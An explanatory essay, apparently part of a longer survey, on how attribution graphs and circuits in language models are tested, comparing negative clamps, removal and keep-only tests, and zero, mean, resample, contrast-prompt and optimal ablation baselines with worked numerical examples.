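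In other recent work, pruning mainly makes graphs easier to read, and a graph can be easy to read without being sufficient. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds transcoder graphs with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, tracing inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. It then removes low-influence nodes and edges, which it describes as useful for "visualization purposes". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that process images as well as text. It deletes edges whose absolute weight is below a threshold, and human experts then derive the final circuit from the graph.

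The FAP results are therefore only a rough guide to how influence-pruned graphs would do. Influence differs from FAP in two ways that probably matter. It ignores the sign of each edge, so two routes with opposite effects on the answer both add to a feature's influence, whereas they cancel in FAP. It also uses only one prompt, so it can rank a feature highly even if that feature is equally active on the corrupted prompt. Like the arithmetic features discussed earlier, such a feature would take up a place in the graph without improving the graph's score against a corrupted baseline.

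I expect influence to need more features than FAP to reach the same score in Chen, He and Mesgarani's test, but we would have to run the test to find out how many more. Adding influence to their comparison as a sixth selection method would not require training anything new, because their transcoders are public and the circuit-tracer library already computes influence for each node.

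## What happens when the graph's features are removed?

Published tests on attribution graphs rarely remove features in the strict sense. In their 2025 case studies, Anthropic's researchers pushed groups of features below zero, and the answers usually changed as the graphs predicted. But a later study found that pushing random features just as hard suppressed a model's original answer about as often as pushing the features chosen from its graph. Losing the answer is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features were necessary.

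### Negative clamps in the acronym and addition graphs

In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues negated the activations of all features in one supernode at a time, using the original model with attention frozen. They then measured how much the other supernodes and the "DAG" logit changed. Suppressing the features for "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" lowered the activations of the features that promote the matching initial. The features that promote "DA" fell when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed, as expected from the graph, where paths from both supernodes lead to them.

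Suppressing the features that promote a second letter "A", or those that promote "DA", had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit. The "A" group has one feature, compared with six in the group for the initial "D", and acts mostly through the "DA" group. Suppressing the "A" feature did have an effect when Ameisen and colleagues increased the strength from −1 to −5.

The addition experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, one path works out the ones digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 switched off the ones-digit path, including the features that look up 6 + 9, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the ones digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had been added to itself. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave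 91, not the 92 that adding the 6 to itself would predict, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Suppressing the features for the approximate values of the two numbers lowered the size estimates and left the ones-digit path alone.

These are good reasons to think the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that the model needs either one, because of how the experiments suppressed the features.

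### What a clamp below zero measures

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They suspect that zeroing features often has too little effect because the experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the roles the graph gives them. Part of the difficulty is that constrained patching requires choosing an end layer.

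A short calculation shows how a negative clamp could make up for an incomplete group. Suppose that a group of features carries a share s of some signal, and that other features or error nodes carry the rest. Multiplying the group's activations by M leaves

1 − s + M × s

of the signal. If the group carries half of it, zeroing leaves 0.5 and a clamp at −1 leaves nothing, so the clamp does what full removal would have done. But if the group carries all of the signal, the same clamp leaves −1, which is the signal reversed. Without an estimate of s, we can't tell which of these happened.

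The objection to negative clamps is that they do more than remove a feature. A transcoder feature is always zero or positive, so a negative clamp gives the model an input it never receives in normal use. If the answer disappears, the cause may be that unfamiliar input and not the missing feature. In the five-node graph from earlier, feature A contributes +4 to a logit difference of 6. Zeroing A leaves 2, so the model still gives the right answer and A isn't strictly necessary. Clamping A at −1 makes the difference −2, which flips the answer.

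When contributions simply add up, we can work out how much a feature must contribute for its suppression to flip the answer:

| Clamp | Share of the logit difference needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | more than all of it |
| −1 | more than a half |
| −5 | more than a sixth |

At a multiplier of −5, a feature of modest importance can look indispensable. Reporting the effect at zero next to the effect at −1 would require one more run per group, and a null result at zero would be informative.

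### The links that a test is bound to confirm

Suppressing a feature at any strength while attention is frozen is almost certain to lower the features it feeds directly, so only the later steps really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The effect is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the target feature's own layer.

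The later steps are uncertain because the original MLPs take over once the patched range ends. Those MLPs may not respond as the transcoder does, or other components may compensate. In the acronym graph, the fall in the "D" features after suppressing "Digital" is predictable, but the fall in the "DA" features is informative to the extent that "Digital" acts on them through the "D" features.

Even for these later steps, Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually perturb whole supernodes and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. Their graphs make much finer predictions, with a number for each edge.

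### Zeroing the features for a planned word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports an experiment on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment uses true zero ablation and separates direct effects from later ones. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The transcoder graphs for such prompts contain features for the planned word.

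The experimenters selected these features automatically from those active on the last token of the prompt. They kept a feature if it promotes the planned word (or its beginning) or if at least five of its ten most activating texts contain that word. They then set the selected features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly.

Removing the planning features lowered the probability of the correct article when it was "an", but hardly changed it when it was "a". The graphs contain roughly equal numbers of planning features in both cases. The effects probably differ because "a" is far more common, so the models produce it by default and need the planned word only to produce "an". So the features for a planned "biologist" may appear in a graph even though the model would have written "a" without them.

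As a control, the experimenters zeroed random features active at the same position, which harmed performance only occasionally. They then ablated the planning features again with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. This did less damage, so part of the effect must run through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Frozen direct edges can't guarantee this kind of indirect effect.

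### Is necessity too strict a standard?

Ameisen and colleagues aim for mechanistic faithfulness, testing whether a perturbation changes the other features and the output as the graph predicts. They don't claim that everything in their graphs is necessary. They call necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" because a mechanism can matter even if the model would produce the same output without it, especially when several mechanisms work in parallel.

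Removing one feature at a time is an unreliable test of necessity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small showed that a model can lose its main route to the answer and still give it. Most active transcoder features also have no measurable effect when patched one at a time, so nearly the whole graph would fail a strict test of each feature.

Researchers who patch circuits respond by removing sets of components, as in the tests for minimality and subset completeness. Under minimality, two parallel mechanisms can both count as part of the circuit, because each matters once the other is removed. Subset completeness requires more than checking the direction of an effect, because the circuit must predict both when the answer survives and when it fails.

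An attribution graph of 55 nodes has about 36 quadrillion subsets, too many to test. But if a researcher has grouped the nodes into ten supernodes, there are only 1,024 combinations to remove, and each takes one run of the model and one of the circuit. In the addition graph, a researcher could remove the ones-digit path, then the size estimates, then both, and compare the answers. The acronym and addition experiments suppressed only one supernode at a time.

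Part of the original objection still stands. An attribution graph normally includes only features that were active on the prompt, so it can't contain a backup that starts working only after other features are removed. A graph could therefore describe correctly what the model did and still fail subset completeness, because the test also depends on what the model would do after a removal. The missing backups matter to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing these features, but someone who only wants to know how the model produced this one answer can reasonably accept the graph without them.

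### Random features suppress the answer too

Birardi and Paulo provide the best evidence on how much a removal result means without a control. They sorted the features of Gemma-2-2B's graphs into labelled supernodes, then tested the labels with swaps. For example, on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified those for another city, state and capital. They counted a swap as a hit if the model's continuation contained the new answer. They let attention change during the swaps.

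They used four kinds of question: state capitals (2,450 swaps), the author of the book in which a character appears (90), the founder of the company behind a product (132), and the first name of a painting's painter (90). They compared the labelled features with two controls:

- The random control used the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant supernodes.
- The influence-matched control took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence equalled that of the labelled set.

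The amplification strength was tuned by search for every set below. The first column also takes the best of seven combinations of supernodes for each swap, while the second always uses all three supernodes (for capitals, these are the city, the state and the capital).

| Hits | Labelled, best combination | Labelled, all three | Random | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
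| Books | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The second column is the fairer comparison, because the influence-matched control had only one set of features to try. The labelled features still do better in every category, though only narrowly for paintings, where the influence-matched figure comes from only 56 of the 90 swaps. Birardi and Paulo also measured the margin between the new answer's logit and that of the best competing answer. At the default strength, the labelled features' average margin exceeded that of the best random sets by 6.5 for books, 4.1 for capitals, 2.3 for products and 0.2 for paintings.

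An earlier version of one of their controls shows how much trying several combinations can help. They took the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features of the Dallas graph and tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about 49 other states. When they used the supernode labels and tested different combinations, the control worked for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. When they reran it with each set as a single block, it worked for only 6%, 12% and 2%.

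For the question of necessity, the more important figures are how often the original answer disappeared, whatever replaced it. These are for the default strengths:

| Original answer suppressed | Labelled | Random |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the answer more often than the labelled ones. If the only measure had been loss of the original answer, the random features would have seemed more necessary. Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing an answer requires only enough disruption, while producing a particular new one requires features that encode it.

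However, the swaps did more than remove features. Each one also amplified other features by a factor of 20, and amplifying a random set of features that much could disrupt the model by itself. The suppression also went further than ablation. Birardi and Paulo describe adding −2 times each feature's contribution to the residual stream, which leaves −1 times the original, the same as Anthropic's clamp. They add these contributions at several downstream layers, which can count an effect twice when features are cross-layer, as discussed earlier. The table shows that a lost answer is weak evidence about which features caused the loss, but it doesn't show that ablating random features alone would break the model.

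### Removal and keep-only tests on the same predictions

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran removal and keep-only tests on the same predictions. When he removed random parts of the model without amplifying anything, the answer almost always stayed the same. Each of his nodes is one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, rather than a transcoder feature. A channel is one of the numbers that a head multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to the residual stream. He avoided trained dictionaries because a dictionary is a second model that one has to understand first, so his method has no error nodes.

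Most of his tests use a model he trained himself with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 such components. He studied predictions where the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3, and ranked the components by their signed contribution to that token's logit. On the median prediction, the 53 highest-ranked components added up to 90% of the net total. It took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total when contributions were counted by absolute value, because thousands of components contribute negatively and largely cancel others that contribute positively.

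Oskin deleted components at the position of the prediction, starting with the largest contributor, until the top token changed. Among the predictions that changed, this took a median of 13 components. Deleting equal numbers of random components changed at most 5% of predictions, even at 128 components. The logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the deleted contributions, because the remaining components made up for the rest.

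He also compared the signed ranking with a ranking by absolute contribution. To measure how specific the damage was, he divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all other logits. With 16 components removed, the score was 5.1 for the signed ranking and 2.9 for the absolute one. The absolute ranking includes components that oppose the answer, and deleting those can raise the answer's logit. Influence in attribution graphs also ignores signs, so a removal test on an influence-pruned graph may have the same problem.

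For the keep-only test, Oskin kept a set of components at the position of the prediction, set all the others there to zero, and let the kept ones recompute. Other positions ran normally. He counted a set as sufficient if the model's top token stayed the same. This is easier than recovering most of the logit difference, and it applies to one position only. The eight components with the largest contributions passed on just 7% of predictions, so he used a separate search:

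1. Start with the components whose removal changes the prediction.
2. Find the member whose output has dropped the most because its own inputs are gone, and add the components that supply it. Repeat until the model gives the original token.
3. Delete every member that the set can do without.

The search found a sufficient set on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median size of eight. Random sets of the same size were never sufficient. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got right with nothing kept, since those successes can't be attributed to any set. In twelve models trained by others, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the typical sufficient set had between two and 16 components.

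These sets aren't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded almost as often but found different sets, with an average overlap of 0.31 (the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets). A fifth of the pairs had no members in common. If two sets with nothing in common are each sufficient, neither can be strictly necessary. The search also checks the known answer at every step, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but doesn't provide a way to predict its members.

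### Why tracing ancestors favours the removal test

Oskin had first tried to find a sufficient set by tracing backwards, much as one builds an attribution graph. He began with the 53 components that carry 90% of the prediction. For each neuron among them, he added the earlier components that supply 90% of its input, then did the same for the new neurons until there was nothing left to add. The resulting set had 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. He didn't trace attention channels further, since they read from other positions.

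Keeping only these 736 components worked less well than keeping only the 736 with the largest direct contributions. Oskin concludes that the traced graph is useful for necessity but not for sufficiency. The necessity result also holds when the graph is cut drastically. On a typical prediction, deleting just the 13 largest direct contributors changed the answer.

Part of the explanation is that deleting any one step of a six-step chain breaks the computation, so a removal test can succeed even if the graph has missed the other five. A keep-only test succeeds only if all six steps are present at close to their normal strength. If the kept components supply 90% of the normal input at each step, and the effects are proportional, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the signal is left after six steps.

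Cancellation among inputs probably makes this worse. Oskin found that about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of a neuron's net input, but that it takes many thousands to account for 90% of the sum of the inputs' absolute values. The net input is thus what remains after large opposing contributions cancel. Zeroing most of the model changes the outputs of the earlier components that are kept, so the net input can end up far from its normal value.

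Tracing also helps with removal because it follows every route that was active on the prompt, including both branches of an OR gate, so deleting the traced set cuts them all at once. For the keep-only test, one working branch would be enough, and the second uses up space. Of Oskin's 736 components, 683 are included because they supply other components, whereas a set of the same size taken from the ranking contains only the strongest direct contributors.

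Influence pruning also works backwards from the output, so a pruned attribution graph will probably do better on removal tests than on keep-only tests. The parallel is imperfect because attribution graphs cover every position in the prompt, contain error nodes, and keep features that oppose the answer. Deleting the opposing features would partly offset the damage from deleting the supporting ones.

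## How does the ablation baseline change the verdict?

The ablation baseline is the value that replaces an ablated activation, and it can affect a score as much as the choice of circuit does. Scores for transcoder features also depend on the baseline, but partly for different reasons than scores for attention heads, because a sparse feature is usually zero and an attention head's output almost never is.

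### What each baseline deletes

Suppose an attention head contributes 12 to the logit difference on the current prompt. Of this, 10 is the same on every prompt in the task, and the other 2 is a signal that the first name is the right answer. On prompts where the second name is right, the head contributes 8. Zero ablation removes all 12. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the head's mean contribution is 10, so mean ablation removes 2. Replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt with the other answer removes 4, because this removes the signal for the first name and adds one for the second.

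| Baseline | What replaces the activation | What it deletes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component wrote | Nothing |
| Noise | The value after adding random noise, usually to the prompt's embeddings | Part of the information in the noised tokens | The rest, distorted |
| Mean | An average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across it |
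| Resample | The value on another prompt from the task | What is specific to this prompt | What the task's prompts share |
| Contrast prompt | The value on an edited copy of the prompt | What the edit changed | Everything else |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least damage | Everything specific to this prompt | Whatever constant is most useful |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a head or MLP. Later layers may have learned to rely on the constant 10 in the example, and removing it can break them even if the head has nothing to do with the task.

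A mean-ablation baseline depends on which prompts the tester averages over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so their means kept the information that a name should come next but removed the information about which one. A mean over ordinary web text would have removed most of both kinds of information.

Resampling uses only values that the component really takes, but the replacement contains its own information, including another prompt's answer.

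### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested three published circuits. It describes an ablation test by six choices: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it compared had made the same six choices.

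The published 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from ablating nodes, with means over about seven reference sentences per template, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues changed these details one at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges, not nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
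| Resample, instead of using means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Steadily higher |
| Compute a percentage per prompt, then average | Much higher |

The drop from resampling was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The circuit also did better on prompts in which the repeated name comes first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John".

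The edge result is the most troubling because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so the edge test fits their hypothesis best. The edge test also ablates more than the node test, which lets the kept heads influence each other through connections outside the circuit. A higher score after ablating more suggests that some of those connections were working against the right answer. A score well over 100% is a failure if the aim is to match the model.

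The effect of the reference set probably comes from noise in the means. An average over a few sentences still contains traces of the names in them, so it pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. With more sentences, the traces cancel out.

The order of averaging matters because the full model's logit difference varies between prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on both. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 300% and 60%, which average 180%. When the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, that prompt's percentage becomes very large. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

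Even without the outliers, the circuit's results were far from the model's on many prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. This is especially important for attribution graphs because each graph is meant to explain the model's behavior on a single prompt.

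The other two circuits were also sensitive to the baseline. The docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model without MLPs, completes the name of the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers tested it by resampling nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did far better with mean values than with resampled ones. Testing it only at the token positions in its description lowered the scores so much that they suspect it also performs significant computation at other positions.

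The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Replacing everything in the model with its mean gave about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing among three sports. Resampling everything from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the replacement values favor a specific wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, much worse than under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

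### When the correct circuit itself changes

The true circuit can depend on the baseline, so these scores may not be different estimates of how close a circuit is to a single true one. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, a small transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. A tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a short program, with no training. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the right outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

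The program shows that the model uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only for the position of each token. The positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces them with identical values. The model's output doesn't change, so under resampling the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the positions and the model fails, so under zero ablation the edge is part of the circuit.

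An earlier study graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, which it treated as the ground truth. All three methods resampled activations or approximated resampling, and they appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and graded all three against the resampling circuit instead, which all three recovered perfectly.

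In their view, the choice of ablation partly determines the task. If we want the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, we should use zero ablation. If we assume a name comes next and ask how the model picks the right one, we should use mean ablation over similar sentences. Both choices are reasonable, but a circuit that passes one test can fail the other.

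### Optimal ablation

Some of the differences between baselines come from damage unrelated to the missing component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement value can hurt a model's performance. One is deletion, which removes information the model needed, and the other is spoofing, which inserts false information that may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or create a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's importance should include the damage from deletion but not from spoofing.

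They therefore replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with the component set to a, M)

where M is the full model, the average is over prompts from the task, and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No baseline that ignores the current prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so the best constant is at least as good as either. Resampling draws a value at random from other prompts, so its expected loss is the average of the losses those values would give as constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. If half of the draws give a loss of 2 and half give a loss of 4, resampling has an expected loss of 3, while the best constant has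 a loss of 2 or less. None of these baselines gives the model any information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss from the other baselines to spoofing.

One study measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It used matched contrast prompts as the reference, because a prompt that shares most of its words with the original should cause little spoofing.

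| Baseline | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt results | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this baseline's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over contrast prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Contrast prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also ranks the components in a rather different order of importance, as the low rank correlation shows.

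They also compared optimal ablation with noise in GPT-2 XL, on prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the subject's words with either noise or the constants trained for optimal ablation, then restored the clean values of a few layers to see which layers bring the answer back. The best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with trained constants. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with trained constants, so the trained constants showed more precisely where the model retrieves the fact.

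Whole circuits also look better under optimal ablation. Li and Janson searched for the best indirect-object circuit of 1,000 edges under each baseline. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with contrast prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand looked nearly optimal for their size under optimal ablation. On indirect objects, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other baselines, searches found smaller circuits with a loss 84–85% lower than the handmade ones. Li and Janson argue that the handmade circuits probably contain the important components, so the other baselines must exaggerate how much is missing.

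That argument is weaker than the rest because it depends on the handmade circuits being correct. Wang and colleagues found by greedy search that their circuit was incomplete. A baseline that favors the circuit as much as possible may also hide real gaps.

Optimal ablation also calls for caution because its constant is trained to lower the loss. The constant can't carry information about which name is right on a particular prompt, but it can carry information that holds for the whole task, such as that a name comes next. In this respect, optimal ablation is like replacing activations with their mean over the task, and it leaves out the parts of the model that supply this general information. It is also slow, and Mueller and colleagues found it impractical for larger models when they built their benchmark.

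### Do the baselines agree on which circuit is best?

Mueller and colleagues varied the baseline only when finding circuits. They used edge attribution patching, the fast gradient method described earlier, with contrast prompts, means or optimal constants as the baseline, then evaluated every circuit with contrast prompts. The scores below are CMD, the average distance from the full model over many circuit sizes (lower is better). The last row is for a model trained to implement a known circuit, and shows how accurately each ranking separates the true edges from the others (higher is better, and 0.5 is chance).

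| Task and model | Contrast | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Model with a known circuit | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Contrast prompts score best in every comparison except the one where the true edges are known. Mueller and colleagues say this advantage is expected, because finding a circuit with contrast prompts closely resembles the way they evaluate it. The last row supports that explanation, since plain attribution patching identified the true edges better with means or optimal constants than with contrast prompts. But the margin is small, and a refined version of attribution patching with contrast prompts scored higher still, at 0.81.

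Mueller and colleagues argue for contrast prompts on the grounds that each component is then set only to a value it would take on some input. This is true of each component separately, but the model may never produce the combination of clean and contrast values, which is part of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

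*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have very few nonzero weights, prefers mean ablation because it gives much more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. This fits the earlier examples, since a paired prompt only reveals what differs within the pair. The paper acknowledges criticisms that mean ablation takes the model outside its normal range, affects performance unpredictably, and deletes variation the model needs. It also reports that a stricter test, which replaces activations with values from other real inputs, was much harder to pass.

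*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests every circuit using contrast prompts as the ablation baseline. When it switched to mean ablation, the accuracy of two docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to 0.00, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92. Circuits in the models without this extra training were similarly sensitive when the test ablated a comparable share of edges, and those that stayed accurate under other baselines generally kept most of the graph. Smaller circuits are therefore more sensitive to the choice of baseline, presumably because the test replaces more of the model. Pruned attribution graphs keep a very small share of the available features, so they are among the more sensitive cases.

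The baseline doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples give every sum one too high, so that a model following the pattern should also add one. Ablating a small group of attention heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100%. This happened with zero ablation, with means from 100 ordinary addition prompts, and with a replacement chosen for each prompt. The heads seem to do one separable job here, which any of the three baselines removes. But this test removed only a few heads, and a keep-only test replaces far more of the model.

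### Why zero is a natural value for a feature

Transcoder features are nearly always at zero, so setting one to zero puts it in a state that is common when the model runs. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder for the 18-layer model, 88 of 10 million features are active per token, which means the average feature is at zero on all but about one token in 114,000. The usual objection to zero ablation, that a head or an MLP is never at zero, therefore doesn't apply to a single feature.

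Zero is a realistic value for each feature, but setting many features to zero at once creates an unrealistic combination. With every feature at zero, the transcoder outputs only its constant bias, if it has one, an output that no ordinary token produces. A test that keeps only 50 features on a prompt with thousands of active ones comes close to this.

The mean activation of a sparse feature depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, with an activation of 5. Its mean over general text is 0.00005, so mean ablation and zero ablation are nearly the same for that feature. They still differ for the whole dictionary, because the tiny means of millions of features, multiplied by their decoder vectors, add up to a substantial vector. This vector plus the bias is the transcoder's average output. Replacing every feature with its general-text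 mean therefore gives each MLP a typical output, while setting every feature to zero leaves only the bias.

A feature's mean activation over the prompts of a single task can be large. In Marks and colleagues' agreement sentences, for example, a feature for plural subjects would have a mean of roughly half its usual activation. The feature may never take this mean value. With the JumpReLU activation function, a feature whose activation is 3 on one prompt in four and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.75, but if its threshold is 2, the function can only output zero or a number of at least 2.

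A contrast prompt avoids such impossible values and, as with the arithmetic features discussed earlier, keeps the context that the two prompts share. Under zero ablation, a graph has to include the features for that context to do well. Chen, He and Mesgarani used a corrupted prompt, so their circuits didn't need to explain why the model predicted a name.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applies the same approach to autoencoder features on the indirect-object task, running keep-only and removal tests with a contrast baseline. The tests used features that tracked a human-chosen concept well, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The removal test gave these features their values from a contrast prompt and left the rest fixed, which should make the model switch to the contrast prompt's name. The keep-only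 test held these features fixed and changed all the rest, which should leave the model's original answer in place. Both tests worked well with an F1 threshold of 0.6. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, the switch worked much less often, but holding only the features above 0.8 fixed was still enough to keep the original answer. The few best features were thus sufficient to maintain the answer but not to change it, probably because other features carried the same information.

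### The five-node example under three baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison, as the small graph from earlier shows. Its nodes contribute +4 (A), +1 (B), +3 (C), −3 (D) and +1 (the error node E) to a logit difference of 6. Suppose that only A's contribution varies across the task's prompts. It might be 4 on one prompt in four and 0 on the others, which gives mean contributions of 1, 1, 3, −3 and 1 for A to E. On a contrast prompt with the opposite answer, A contributes −4 and the other contributions are unchanged.

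The table gives the logit difference that remains when the test keeps only the listed nodes. E is outside every circuit, so the test always ablates it. Raw percentages are shares of 6, and normalised percentages subtract the empty circuit's score first.

| Kept nodes | Zero | Mean | Mean, normalised | Contrast | Contrast, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 4 (67%) | 6 (100%) | 100% | 6 (100%) | 100% |
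| {A, B} | 5 (83%) | 6 (100%) | 100% | 6 (100%) | 100% |
| {B, C, D} | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) | 0% | −2 (−33%) | 0% |
| none | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) | 0% | −2 (−33%) | 0% |

Under zero ablation, A alone recovers two thirds of the logit difference, and adding B helps. Under mean ablation, A alone recovers all of it, because the means of the ablated nodes add 1 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 2 to A's 4, and adding B gives no improvement. Someone who reads "100%" without knowing the baseline could wrongly conclude that A produces the whole logit difference by itself.

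For {B, C, D}, the raw mean score is 50%, although the circuit contains nothing that distinguishes this prompt from others in the task. Normalising gives 0%, because the empty circuit also scores 50%. Under the contrast baseline, the raw score is negative because A's replacement value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and normalising again gives 0%. The empty circuit's score is therefore worth reporting along with the percentages, especially for raw scores.

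However, normalising doesn't make the baselines agree. With zero ablation the empty circuit scores 0, so normalising leaves the score of {B, C, D} at 17%. That score comes from B, which contributes 1 to the answer. B contributes the same amount on every prompt of the task, so it counts as background under the other two baselines.

The example also shows that a contrast baseline can give a circuit a lower score than zero ablation does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling as an upper bound on how well a circuit would do by itself. That is true of {A}, which scores 100% under the contrast baseline and 67% under zero, but not of {B, C, D}, which scores −33% under contrast and 17% under zero. The bound fails when a circuit omits the node that matters, because the omitted node then pushes the output toward the wrong answer. The same paper compares each of its circuits with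 100 random sets of edges of equal size. This control would help under any baseline, because the random sets receive the same support from the ablated parts as the circuit does.

### What baseline should an error node get?

None of the arguments for zeroing features applies to error nodes. The error is a dense vector that is almost never zero, and it can be large, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One might use the mean error instead, but over general text that is probably close to zero anyway. Suppose that a transcoder has a trainable bias b, and that its training minimises the average of |y − ŷ|², where y is the MLP's output and ŷ the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty that doesn't involve b. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b must be zero:

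average of (y − ŷ) = 0

The average error over the training text is then zero, because the bias would have absorbed any nonzero average. So for error nodes, zero ablation and mean ablation over general text are nearly the same. A mean over the prompts of one task can be quite different, since the transcoder may make the same mistake on all of them.

With a contrast prompt, the consistent choice is to give each error node its value on that prompt. Any part of the error that is the same on both prompts then stays, and any part that helps distinguish the two answers changes. If E in the example contributed +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the contrast prompt, keeping {A} would leave 4 − 1 + 1 + 3 − 3 = 4. The empty circuit would score −4, so the normalised score would be (4 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 80%. Leaving E at its clean value throughout would raise the score to 100% and hide the part of the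 answer that runs through the error node.

### What a contrast prompt means for a graph of one prompt

An attribution graph is built from one prompt, with no contrasting prompt, but mean ablation and optimal ablation need a set of prompts similar enough to the original for their token positions to correspond. With only one prompt, the mean is the clean activation. The constant that best preserves the output is also the clean activation, or any other value that gives the same output. Either baseline would then give every graph a score of 100%, including an empty one.

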